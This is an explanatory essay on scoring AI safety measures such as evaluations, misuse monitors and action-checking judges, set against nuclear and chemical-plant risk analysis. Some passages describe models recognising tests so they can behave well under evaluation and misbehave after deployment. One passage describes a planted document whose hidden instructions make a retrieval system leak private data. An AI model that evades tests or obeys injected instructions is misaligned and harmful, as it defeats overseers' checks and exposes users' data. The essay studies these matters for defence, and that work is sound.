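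Even with the better test, slightly more than half of the flagged models are safe, but the developer should still withhold all of them. The loss from withholding a model is a fifth of the loss from releasing a dangerous one, so withholding is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 20%, and a flag from this test raises that chance to 47%.

If the prior is 1%, a flag raises it only to about 7%. The developer should then release the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. A developer that withheld every flagged model anyway would have an expected loss of 2.3, compared with 1 without the test.

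A very high prior also makes the test worthless, because the developer should withhold the model even if it passes. By Böttcher and Felder's formulas, this test is worth running only if the prior is between about 3% and 53%. It is most valuable at 20%, where releasing and withholding the model would be equally good choices without a test. Similarly, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that testing a child with a fever makes sense only if the result could change the decision to treat.

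Some developers would release the model whatever the test showed, perhaps because a competitor is about to release one. For them, the test has zero value, however accurate it is. A developer that acted on half of the flags, chosen at random, would get half the value, or 2.3.

### Cheaper safeguards can make a test worth less

The test's value also depends on which responses are available. Suppose the developer can add safeguards that make a dangerous model harmless, instead of withholding it. If the safeguards cost 10 per model, the test is worth 6.3, more than before. If they cost 5, it is worth only 2.15, because the developer's best choice without a test is then to add them to every model. The only benefit of testing is the money saved on models that don't need them.

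In the second case, the test increases the expected harm. Without it, every model has safeguards and no harm occurs. With it, the 2% of models that are dangerous but pass are released without safeguards, which adds an expected loss of 2. The test is still worth running because it saves more than that on safeguards, but its risk reduction would be negative on a metric that counts only harm.

An evaluation therefore has no fixed risk reduction that a developer could list beside a monitor's. It has to be scored together with a prior and a rule for acting on the result. The 4.6 in the worked case also comes from the test and the decision to withhold together, since neither would achieve it alone.

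A developer may need more than one test result to decide how to respond. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing a model both before and after adding safeguards. If the model has dangerous capabilities but consistently refuses to use them, the developer might release it through a service it can monitor. If the model still helps with dangerous requests, the developer needs stronger safeguards before releasing it.

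A result can also come too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that testing before release does not catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company uses it internally. If a quarter of the harm from a dangerous model happened before the release decision, the test in the worked case would be worth 2.6.

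### When models recognise tests

A language model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas testing for a gene doesn't change the gene. Newer models are better at recognising tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from deployment prompts.

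A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so they treat the resulting scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to recognising tests. Models can clearly recognise many tests, but it is much less certain how much this distorts the results. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

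A dangerous model that behaves well during tests lowers the sensitivity in the formula. If such a model recognised half of the tests that would have caught it, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40% and the value from 4.6 to 1.4. If sensitivity fell below 22.5%, the test would have no value, because a flag would no longer be a good enough reason to withhold the model. A model that recognises a test can also lower the specificity. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no real consequences, which could cause a false alarm.

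### When benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a high score flags the model, so a saturated test flags nearly every model. Its sensitivity stays high, but its specificity falls sharply. In the worked case, the test becomes worthless once specificity drops below about 64%.

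Something like this may have happened with the biological weapons tests that led several companies to add safeguards in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The tests may have been right, but either way, adding safeguards is sensible when a test can no longer clear a model. If a developer plans to add safeguards to every future model anyway, though, running the same test again has no value for that decision. The developer would need a harder test that could show when the existing safeguards are no longer enough.

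Saturation has the opposite effect on a refusal benchmark, where a high score counts as safe. If nearly every model passes, dangerous models pass too, so the benchmark's sensitivity collapses.

### Deterrence, outsiders and research

Supporters can reply that release decisions are only part of the purpose of evaluations. Evaluations might also deter bad behaviour, inform people outside the company and guide research. Analysts can count some of these benefits, but they need to know more than the test's accuracy.

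An outside test might deter carelessness, since a developer that expects one might train its model more carefully. If this lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 8%, the expected loss with the test would fall from 5.4 to 4.7. Yet the formula, applied to the new prior, would value the test at only 3.3, down from 4.6, because there would be less danger left for it to find. To include deterrence, the analyst has to subtract 4.7 from the expected loss of 10 without testing, which gives 5.3. This is easy to calculate, but it requires an estimate of how careless the developer would have been if it had expected no test.

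Tests could also deter an AI system from misbehaving. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models testing as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI, which can achieve its goals only by misbehaving after deployment. If the AI can't tell testing from deployment, it has to either behave well in both or risk getting caught in the test. An AI that recognises the test can behave well during it and misbehave after deployment, so test recognition weakens deterrence as well as detection.

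Other people's reactions can make information harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that information never has negative value for somebody deciding alone, because they can always ignore it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that its value can be negative when an attacker responds to what the defender knows. For example, publishing that a model is unusually good at writing malware could attract criminals to it.

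METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own evaluations, although it thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence. METR's evaluations gave outsiders more reason for confidence but didn't make the model safer. An analyst could count the evaluations as risk reduction only if a different result would have led somebody, such as a regulator or a customer, to act differently.

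According to Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues, Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee always requires a claim about a test's effect on health, but also allows a separate claim for the "value of knowing". AI evaluators could do the same, reporting what outsiders learned without converting it into deaths prevented.

Research is harder to score because it may reduce risk in some ways and increase it in others. In the forum post *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) suggests that benchmarks improve forecasts, help people decide which defences to build and could support treaty verification. The main drawback listed is that benchmarks may speed up AI development. The commenter MichaelDickens considers this by far the biggest drawback, because benchmarks attract investment and help companies build more powerful systems. He also doubts that warnings matter,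 since companies have released models despite worrying results. The safeguards added in 2025 and the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview show that this doubt goes too far.

A research funder could estimate part of the benefit with the same formula, by asking how often a benchmark result would move money to a better project. It would then need to subtract the harm from faster AI development. Nobody in that discussion quantified either effect, though another commenter, NickLaing, guessed that the net effect is probably negative.

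## Nuclear power: one accident frequency for pumps, procedures and people

A nuclear plant also depends on equipment, tests and training. Engineers can compare them because each affects how often the plant would have the same kind of accident. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, and if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts. The expected number of such accidents per year is the core damage frequency. Meltdowns are too rare to measure this frequency at a single plant, so engineers use a method called probabilistic risk assessment to calculate it from the rates of more common failures, such as a pump not starting.

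### From a failed pump to a damaged core

The analysis starts with initiating events, which are faults that put the core at risk, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches into success and failure at every safety system that should respond. Each path ends in either a safe shutdown or a damaged core. The probability of failure at a branch comes from a fault tree, which traces the failure of a whole system back to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it.

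Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years and has a large pipe break once every 100 years. In both cases, two emergency pumps should take over. Either pump can cool the core alone, and each fails 3% of the time. Both draw water through the same valve, which sticks shut one time in 10,000. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks, with a probability of (0.03 × 0.03) + 0.0001 = 0.001.

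If emergency cooling fails after a loss of normal cooling, the operators still have time to follow a procedure that brings in water from another source. They fail at this one time in ten. After a pipe break, the water drains away too fast for them to help. The two paths to a damaged core are then

loss of normal cooling: 0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year

pipe break: 0.01 per year × 0.001 = 0.00001 per year.

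The core damage frequency is their sum, 0.00002 per year, or 20 accidents per million reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The plant's owner can now compare three very different improvements:

| Improvement | What changes | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 |
| Spare pump | Three pumps have to fail instead of two | 2.5 |
| Better procedure | Operators fail 5% of the time instead of 10% | 15 |
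| Stronger pipe | It breaks once in 500 years instead of once in 100 | 12 |

The spare pump is the best of the three, provided the pumps fail independently. It would be much less useful if a common-cause failure, such as a flood, could disable all the pumps at once.

The improvements also change each other's value. On its own, the better procedure prevents five accidents per million reactor-years. Once the plant has the spare pump, the same procedure prevents only about 0.6, because the operators rarely need it. Adding the separate benefits of the pump and the procedure would give 22.5 accidents prevented, more than the plant had to begin with.

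Core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant, because most reactors sit inside a strong containment building. Analysts therefore also calculate the large early release frequency, which counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. If the containment fails early in a tenth of core damage accidents, the invented plant has two such releases per million reactor-years. A stronger building that halved that chance would prevent one of them, but the core damage frequency would stay at 20, so the building would have no benefit on that metric alone.

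### Ranking the parts

Engineers also use several importance measures to find out which parts of a plant matter most. The Fussell-Vesely importance of a part is the share of the total risk that comes from accidents in which that part fails. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis and colleagues defined two others. Risk reduction worth is the current risk divided by the risk if the part never failed, and it shows which improvements could reduce the risk most. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the part always failed divided by the current risk, and it shows which parts most need to stay reliable.

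For the invented plant, the results are:

| Part | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two pumps | 90% | 10 | 30 |
| Operators' procedure | 50% | 2 | 5.5 |
| Shared valve | 10% | 1.1 | 1,000 |

The valve ranks last on two of the three measures and first on the third. It is already so reliable that a perfect valve would prevent only two accidents per million reactor-years. But if a maintenance worker left it locked shut, the expected frequency of core damage would be one accident every 50 years. A manager with money for improvements should therefore look at improving the pumps, but an inspector with only an hour should check that the valve is open.

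Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth always give the same order, because one is a function of the other. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give the relation as

risk reduction worth = 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance).

Readers should still check how an analyst has defined each measure, since definitions vary in the literature, as Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, notes.

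An AI developer could rank safeguards in both ways too. If its storage for model weights is already very secure, spending more on that security might reduce risk only slightly, even though weakening it could increase risk more than weakening any other safeguard.

These rankings can mislead because they describe one part at a time. If the invented plant had ten pumps, each would look dispensable on every measure, though losing all ten would put the plant in serious danger. Rankings also change as the plant does. Adding only the third pump raises the valve's share of the risk from 10% to 79%. The NRC uses the measures to help determine how strictly plants must treat each part, but according to its *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, an expert panel makes the final classification.

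### What a plant may trade

Plant owners often want to change something that their licence covers, for example to test a pump less often. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018) explains how the regulator judges such requests. It divides them into regions by how much they would increase the core damage frequency:

| Increase per million reactor-years | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 (Region III) | Considers the request without requiring the plant's total |
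| 1 to 10 (Region II) | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 (Region I) | Does not normally consider it |

If the total appears to be well above 100, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to lower it, even when the requested increase is tiny. The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter, and a request should meet both sets. The frequency of core damage is a proxy for deaths from cancer years later, and the frequency of large early releases is a proxy for deaths soon after an accident. The NRC derived the limits from its safety goals, which define an acceptable risk as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

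Suppose the invented plant wants to test its pumps less often, which would raise each pump's failure rate from 3% to 3.5%. The core damage frequency would rise by 6.5 per million reactor-years, which falls in Region II, and the total would be far below 100, so the NRC would consider the request. If the failure rate rose to 4%, the increase would be 14 per million reactor-years and the request would fall in Region I. A difference of half a percentage point in one estimate can therefore change the regulator's response. The NRC allows for this by treating the boundaries as approximate and examining a request more closely as it nears one.

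The owner might instead offer to make up for the less reliable pumps with better training. If the training halved the operators' failure rate to 5%, the two changes would almost exactly cancel out, and the core damage frequency would stay at 20. But the NRC prefers engineered systems to training and procedures, and it would ask the owner to show that the plant was not relying too heavily on its operators.

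This is part of a wider requirement for defence in depth, or several successive layers of protection. The plant should resist faults, prevent core damage if a fault occurs, contain radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protect people nearby if the material escapes. An owner may not weaken any layer so much that it no longer gives acceptable protection, even if the total looks good. The owner must also keep safety margins, so that equipment can cope if the calculations are somewhat wrong, and monitor the effects of the change.

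Trading between kinds of accident is also limited. In a package of changes, an owner should not accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, in return for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. This applies even if the total risk stays the same, because estimates for rare events are often much less certain.

The NRC says it could have allowed more generous trades, but it chose not to because unanticipated safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios that nobody has thought of is hard to quantify, and extra layers offer some protection against those scenarios. Risk estimates also leave out some known influences. Analysts can estimate how often an operator makes a mistake, but the NRC says they have no method for calculating how a company's management affects the risk.

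Owners have some reason to complain about a requirement for "reasonable balance" among layers, because it gives the regulator a lot of discretion and could force a plant to keep a measure that hardly reduces risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected to a draft of the guide in 2017. In comments published by the NRC, it said that the draft's list of factors might be too prescriptive and that the commissioners had told their staff not to write formal criteria for adequate defence in depth.

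A deterministic requirement applies regardless of how likely an event is, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine deterministic requirements with probabilistic ones. They want the same combination for AI, but point out that developers can't give strong guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand.

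### Predicted and observed accidents

The first large test of the method was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from falling meteorites.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. It also found that the executive summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable.

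About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had long concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. That ranking would have been useful even though the team's estimate of the total risk was doubtful.

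The dispute over totals returned in 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Critics argued that accidents were happening more often than the assessments predicted. By then, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for five badly damaged cores, or one per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times Rasmussen's rate. Since one tsunami caused three of the meltdowns, it may be fairer to count three accidents, or one per 4,800 reactor-years, about four times his rate.

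Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The chance of seeing at least three in that time would be about 4% if the true rate were one in 20,000, and about 18% if it were one in 10,000. Rasmussen's figure therefore looks too low as a world average, but he never offered it as one. His team studied two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Owners also changed their plants after each accident, so the count includes reactors that have since been modified.

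Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment also reply that it is better for comparing designs than for predicting absolute accident rates. If an error inflated all the figures equally, the spare pump would still rank above the better procedure. The NRC similarly argues that an analyst who needs only the change in risk usually has fewer doubtful assumptions to defend, because much of the model stays the same.

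The reply fails when the model leaves out something that affects the options differently. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood hits the invented plant, drowns all the pumps and stops the operators from helping. The true core damage frequency is then 120 per million reactor-years. Over that period, a sea wall that halved the number of floods would prevent 50 accidents, while the spare pump would still prevent about 17.5. An analyst who forgot the flood would value the wall at zero and recommend the pump. Comparisons are safer than totals only if the analyst has included the accidents that each option is meant to prevent.

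### Adapting the method to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues set out a version of the method for general-purpose AI systems. They work with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation that offers their version as a spreadsheet.

An AI assessor works through "aspects" of the system, where a nuclear assessor would list pumps and valves. These aspects are the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access and tools, and the parts of society it could harm. The assessor then writes risk pathways, which are chains of steps from an aspect to a harm. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library, and an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The system later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions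 and sends private data to the attacker.

The assessor can split the probability of a pathway into steps, much as in an event tree:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Test results can inform individual steps. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor would treat this as partial evidence about how often real attackers would succeed.

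Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities would be misleading for harms that have never happened, so the assessor chooses a likelihood band and a severity band. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

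The severity bands also put different harms on one scale, which requires an exchange rate between money and lives. The thresholds imply $10 million per death at four of the six levels. At the fourth level, 40,000 deaths count the same as $40 billion in damage, or $1 million per death. The damage figure may be missing a zero, but if used as written, it would give financial damage ten times as much weight relative to deaths.

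### Can the bands tell two safeguards apart?

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to compare a system's risk before and after adding mitigations. Often the bands are too wide for that. Suppose there is a 5% chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and a developer is choosing between three safeguards with these invented effects:

| Safeguard | Yearly chance of the attack | Risk level |
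|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7 |
| Misuse monitor | 1.1% | 7 |
| Refusal training | 0.9% | 6 |
| Identity checks | 0.11% | 6 |

The monitor prevents more than three quarters of the expected deaths but does not lower the risk level. Refusal training prevents only slightly more deaths and does lower it. Identity checks leave about an eighth as much risk as refusal training, but the two get the same risk level.

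The scale is even less sensitive for the worst disasters. At the top severity level, cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 50% to 2% leaves the risk level at 9. The severity bands are also so wide that a vaccine stockpile could cut a pandemic's deaths from 400 million to 4 million without moving the pandemic to a lower band.

Another problem is that the report card takes the highest risk level in each group of aspects, whereas a reactor analyst adds up the frequencies of the pathways. In the invented nuclear plant, the stronger pipe lowered the total from 20 to 12, but the largest single path, loss of normal cooling, stayed at 10. An analyst who looked only at the maximum would have seen no benefit from the pipe. A safeguard that removed nine of ten equally serious pathways would also leave the highest level unchanged.

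These choices make more sense for finding the worst hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that a severe risk doesn't disappear into an average, and they keep the highest well-supported estimate when assessors disagree. They also object to reducing a whole system to one number, because it hides the differences between risks. Their report card includes an overall maximum, but shows it beside separate results for categories such as public health and critical infrastructure. A company that had never looked at some of these pathways could learn a lot from the exercise.

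The developer can compare safeguards better by going back to the estimates for individual steps. The share of attempts each safeguard stops is enough to rank two that act on the same pathway, but if they act on different pathways, the developer also needs to know the size of each pathway's risk. Two scenarios in the same probability and severity bands can differ widely. With a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and a death toll between 40,000 and 3.5 million, expected deaths could range from 40 to 35,000 a year.

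### How different is an AI system from a reactor?

Wisakanto and colleagues list several reasons why the nuclear method can't be applied to AI unchanged. One is that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power system. This is true of the model itself, but the safeguards around it are easier to separate, since a developer can measure how often a classifier misses a dangerous request or an identity check accepts a false document. A fault tree could include these failures and treat the model as a single part, as some analysts now do in scenarios for AI-assisted cybercrime. Refusal training would be harder to place in the tree, because it changes the model and might affect many branches at once.

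They also say that tests reveal only some of the risks hidden in an AI system. Rasmussen's team had a similar problem because it had to estimate the risk of a major accident before Three Mile Island. But it had records of how ordinary pumps and valves failed, and those records stayed useful because valves of the same design tend to fail in the same ways for years. A developer can test an AI safeguard thousands of times in a day, but the results may be out of date as soon as the developer releases a new model or attackers share a new trick.

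Another difference is that harm from AI can spread and grow through society. Nuclear analysts face a version of this problem too, because the damage from a meltdown depends on the weather, the evacuation and what people do afterwards. They avoid much of the difficulty by ending their analysis at core damage or a large early release. AI developers could also choose an earlier event, such as the theft of a model's weights, and compare the measures that prevent it. But core damage can stand in for radiation deaths because engineers have studied how one leads to the other. The link between stolen weights and deaths is much less clear, and a metric based on theft would leave out misuse by paying customers.

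The most serious difference is that an AI system, or a person misusing it, can look for ways around a safeguard. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast this with engineered systems that follow fixed physics and rules. That makes reactors sound a little too predictable, since operators can misread their instruments and respond wrongly, as they did at Three Mile Island. But those operators were trying to prevent an accident, and the Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage. Improving a reactor's pump doesn't make its valves stick more often. If attackers have two equally promising routes and a developer halves the chance of success on one, a reactor-style calculation shows a 25% fall in risk, but the risk doesn't fall at all if the attackers all switch to the other route.

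## Chemical plants: a reduction factor for each layer

Drawing a fault tree for every tank and reactor would take a chemical company a long time. In the 1990s, Dow and several other companies worked with the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, on a quicker method called layer of protection analysis. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) reports that some companies used it to identify which hazards needed a full study. The analyst gives each safety measure a risk reduction factor and multiplies the factors. Analysts could rate AI safeguards on the same scale, but multiplying the factors overstates the protection if the safeguards tend to fail together.

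### From an alarm to a factor

An analyst starts with one accident and one event that could set it off, such as a loss of cooling water, and estimates how often that event happens. The next step is to list the layers that could still prevent the accident. Each layer gets a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. Dividing one by this probability gives the risk reduction factor. If the layers fail independently,

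accident frequency = frequency of the event ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × …).

Suppose the cooling fails once every ten years, and the plant has an alarm with a reduction factor of 10 and a relief valve with a reduction factor of 100. Together they reduce the accident rate by a factor of 1,000, so the accident should happen once every 10,000 years.

Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces part of a draft international standard that lists typical values:

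| Layer | Fails on demand | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control loop | 10% | 10 |
| Operator responding to an alarm | 10% | 10 |
| Relief valve | 1% | 100 |
| Trained person, no stress | 1% | 100 |
| Person under stress | 50% to 100% | 1 to 2 |
| Vessel built for the highest possible pressure | 0.01% or less | 10,000 or more |

The values are meant to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten. They can also depend heavily on circumstances. The same trained person might reduce risk by a factor of 100 on a calm day and hardly at all in an emergency.

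Analysts can also work backwards from a limit on risk. If they expect an accident at a plant once in 10,000 years and the owner tolerates one in 100,000 years, the next layer must reduce the risk by a factor of at least 10. An AI developer could do the same. If a regulator tolerated 1,000 expected deaths a year and 2,000 were still expected with a monitor in place, the developer would need another safeguard that reduced the risk by a factor of at least two.

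### An overfilled petrol tank

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The vapour exploded, and the fire burned for several days. A task group of regulators and companies later recommended using layer of protection analysis to decide how reliable a depot's overfill protection should be. Its report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2007), works through the method for an invented depot.

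The depot fills one tank each week. Operators miscalculate the free space one time in 100, and their later checks miss a tenth of these mistakes, which gives 0.052 potential overfills a year. Opening the wrong valve adds 0.0052 and a faulty level gauge adds 0.0006. One alarm is connected to the gauge and another to a separate float switch. Their failure rates include the chance that nobody responds.

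| Cause | Potential overfills per year | Gauge alarm fails | Separate alarm fails | Overfills per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculated space | 0.052 | 10% | 1.7% | 88 |
| Wrong valve | 0.0052 | 10% | 1.7% | 9 |
| Faulty gauge | 0.0006 | No credit | 1.7% | 10 |

The gauge alarm gets no credit in the last row because a faulty gauge can't set off its own alarm. Gauge faults therefore account for nearly 10% of actual overfills, though they account for 1% of potential ones.

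Most overfills would kill nobody. The task group assumed a 40% chance that nobody notices the spill in time, a 30% chance that the vapour ignites, a 5% chance that people are nearby and an 80% chance that they die. Together, these factors reduce the estimated frequency to about one fatal explosion every two million years, which is within the limit of one every million years.

As at the nuclear plant, the analyst has to add up the risk from every cause. Chambers, who reviewed many such studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that some analysts considered only one cause, or only the worst. At this depot the worst cause accounts for 82% of overfills, so the error would be small. If there were five equally frequent causes, an analyst who counted only one would understate the risk fivefold. A developer that assessed only one way of misusing its model could understate its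 risk in the same way.

### What counts as a layer

In its final report, also called *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), a second group of regulators and companies required a layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm on a tank is not a layer if nobody can shut the valve. By the same test, a classifier that flags dangerous requests to an AI model gets no reduction factor unless something then blocks them.

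A layer is independent if it shares no sensor, valve or operator with another layer or with the event that starts the accident. In the simplest version of the method, an analyst who finds a shared part counts the two layers as one. More detailed versions allow "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to study how each part could fail.

A layer is auditable if people can keep checking that it works. In Frederickson's example, a plant removes its relief valve once a year to test it. Operators need practice drills for the same reason.

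The rules also limit how much credit a layer can get. An alarm that runs through a plant's ordinary control system can have a factor of at most 10. The staff in Frederickson's example had never seen their temperature control fail, but the analysts still assumed it would fail one time in ten. A perfect record can be weak evidence if it is short. An AI monitor that caught all 20 attacks in a test could still miss up to about 14% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence, which would give it a factor of only seven.

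Depot operators did not always apply the rules well. HSE examined their early studies in a 2009 report, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, and found problems that included optimistic human error rates, counting the same operator's work twice, and ignoring the chance that one cause would disable several pieces of equipment.

### Dividing credit between three safeguards

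The invented AI developer's safeguards fit this method. Refusal training has a reduction factor of 2, the monitor has a factor of 5, and identity checks have a factor of 2. These multiply to 20, so the 10,000 expected deaths a year fall to 500.

It is harder to decide how many of the 9,500 prevented deaths to credit to each safeguard. The monitor prevents 8,000 deaths if the developer adds it first, but only 2,000 if the other two safeguards are already in place, because only 2,500 deaths then remain. In both cases, it reduces the remaining deaths by a factor of five.

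| Safeguard | Factor | Deaths prevented if added first | Deaths prevented if added last | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 2 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,417 |
| Misuse monitor | 5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,667 |
| Identity checks | 2 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,417 |

The safeguards' separate benefits add up to 18,000 deaths prevented. This total is too high, as it was for the nuclear plant's spare pump and better procedure. Crediting each safeguard as though it were added last gives a total of only 3,000.

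The last column uses a method from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who averaged each contribution over every possible order. Three safeguards can be added in six orders. The monitor comes first in two of them and prevents 8,000 deaths, second in two and prevents 4,000, and last in two and prevents 2,000. The average is about 4,667. Shapley credits always add up to the total number of deaths prevented, apart from rounding.

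These credits are less useful for deciding what to do. Removing the monitor would cause 2,000 extra deaths a year, although its credit is 4,667. Adding a fourth safeguard with a factor of two would cut that credit to 3,750, even though the monitor would work as before.

Methods other than Shapley's also ignore order. For example, the developer could divide the total in proportion to the logarithms of the factors, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. This would credit the monitor with about 5,100. No fact about the safeguards determines which division is right, so two companies' credits are comparable only if both use the same method.

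The factors avoid this problem, but only if the safeguards act independently on the same path to harm. Suppose half of the 10,000 deaths come from misuse by customers and half from people using stolen copies of the model. The monitor covers only the customers, so it lowers the total to 6,000. A security measure with a factor of five against theft would, by itself, also lower the total to 6,000. Each has an overall factor of about 1.7. Multiplying these gives 2.8, but the two measures together leave 2,000 deaths, a factor of five. When measures act on separate paths, the deaths they prevent add up, and here each prevents 4,000 regardless of which is introduced first.

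### When layers fail together

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. Engineers often describe it with the beta factor, the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other layers. For two identical layers that each fail with probability *p*,

chance that both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The first part covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time and beta is 10%. Both then fail 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. If each layer fails only 1% of the time, both fail about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01%. The pair's reduction factor is then about 925 instead of 10,000, so the same beta lowers the factor much more when the layers are more reliable.

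A third identical layer would raise the factor only from 925 to just under 1,000, and further copies could never raise it past 1,000, because the shared cause would still make them all fail.

Both alarms at the petrol depot rely on operators, and the task group warned that a major distraction could affect the whole site. The limit of one fatal explosion in a million years leaves little room for this, because the depot would reach it if the separate alarm failed 3.5% of the time, instead of 1.7%, after the gauge alarm had failed.

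The AI developer's factor of 20 also depends on how much the safeguards overlap. Suppose refusal training stops half of all attempts that would otherwise succeed, but the monitor would have caught all of those anyway. The training then adds nothing, and the three safeguards leave 1,000 deaths a year instead of 500.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this kind of overlap between safeguards for AI agents, systems that can act through tools, for example by running commands. A developer can check each action before it runs. Yang tested such checks on 1,119 proposed actions, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block".

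One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models that read the action and gave a verdict. Yang counted how many of the 560 actions labelled "block" each check missed, and how many both checks in each pair missed.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
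| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of these judges alone has a reduction factor of about 9.5. Adding the second judge to the first only halved the misses, while adding the rules to a judge cut them by a factor of about eight, even though the rules alone were slightly less accurate than a judge.

Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help. Three of the judges were from Anthropic and one was from OpenAI. Yang later added one from DeepSeek, and it overlapped with the others about as much as the Anthropic models did with each other. An engineer who looked only for shared sensors or operators might have counted models from two companies as separate layers.

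This can happen even if the judges share no flaw, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the actions are easy and half are hard, and each judge misses 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each judge then misses 10.5% overall. Even if their errors on each action are independent, both judges will miss about 2% of actions, nearly twice the 1.1% that multiplying their overall miss rates predicts. Yang estimated that differences in difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method, and could not tell whether the rest came from a shared mechanism.

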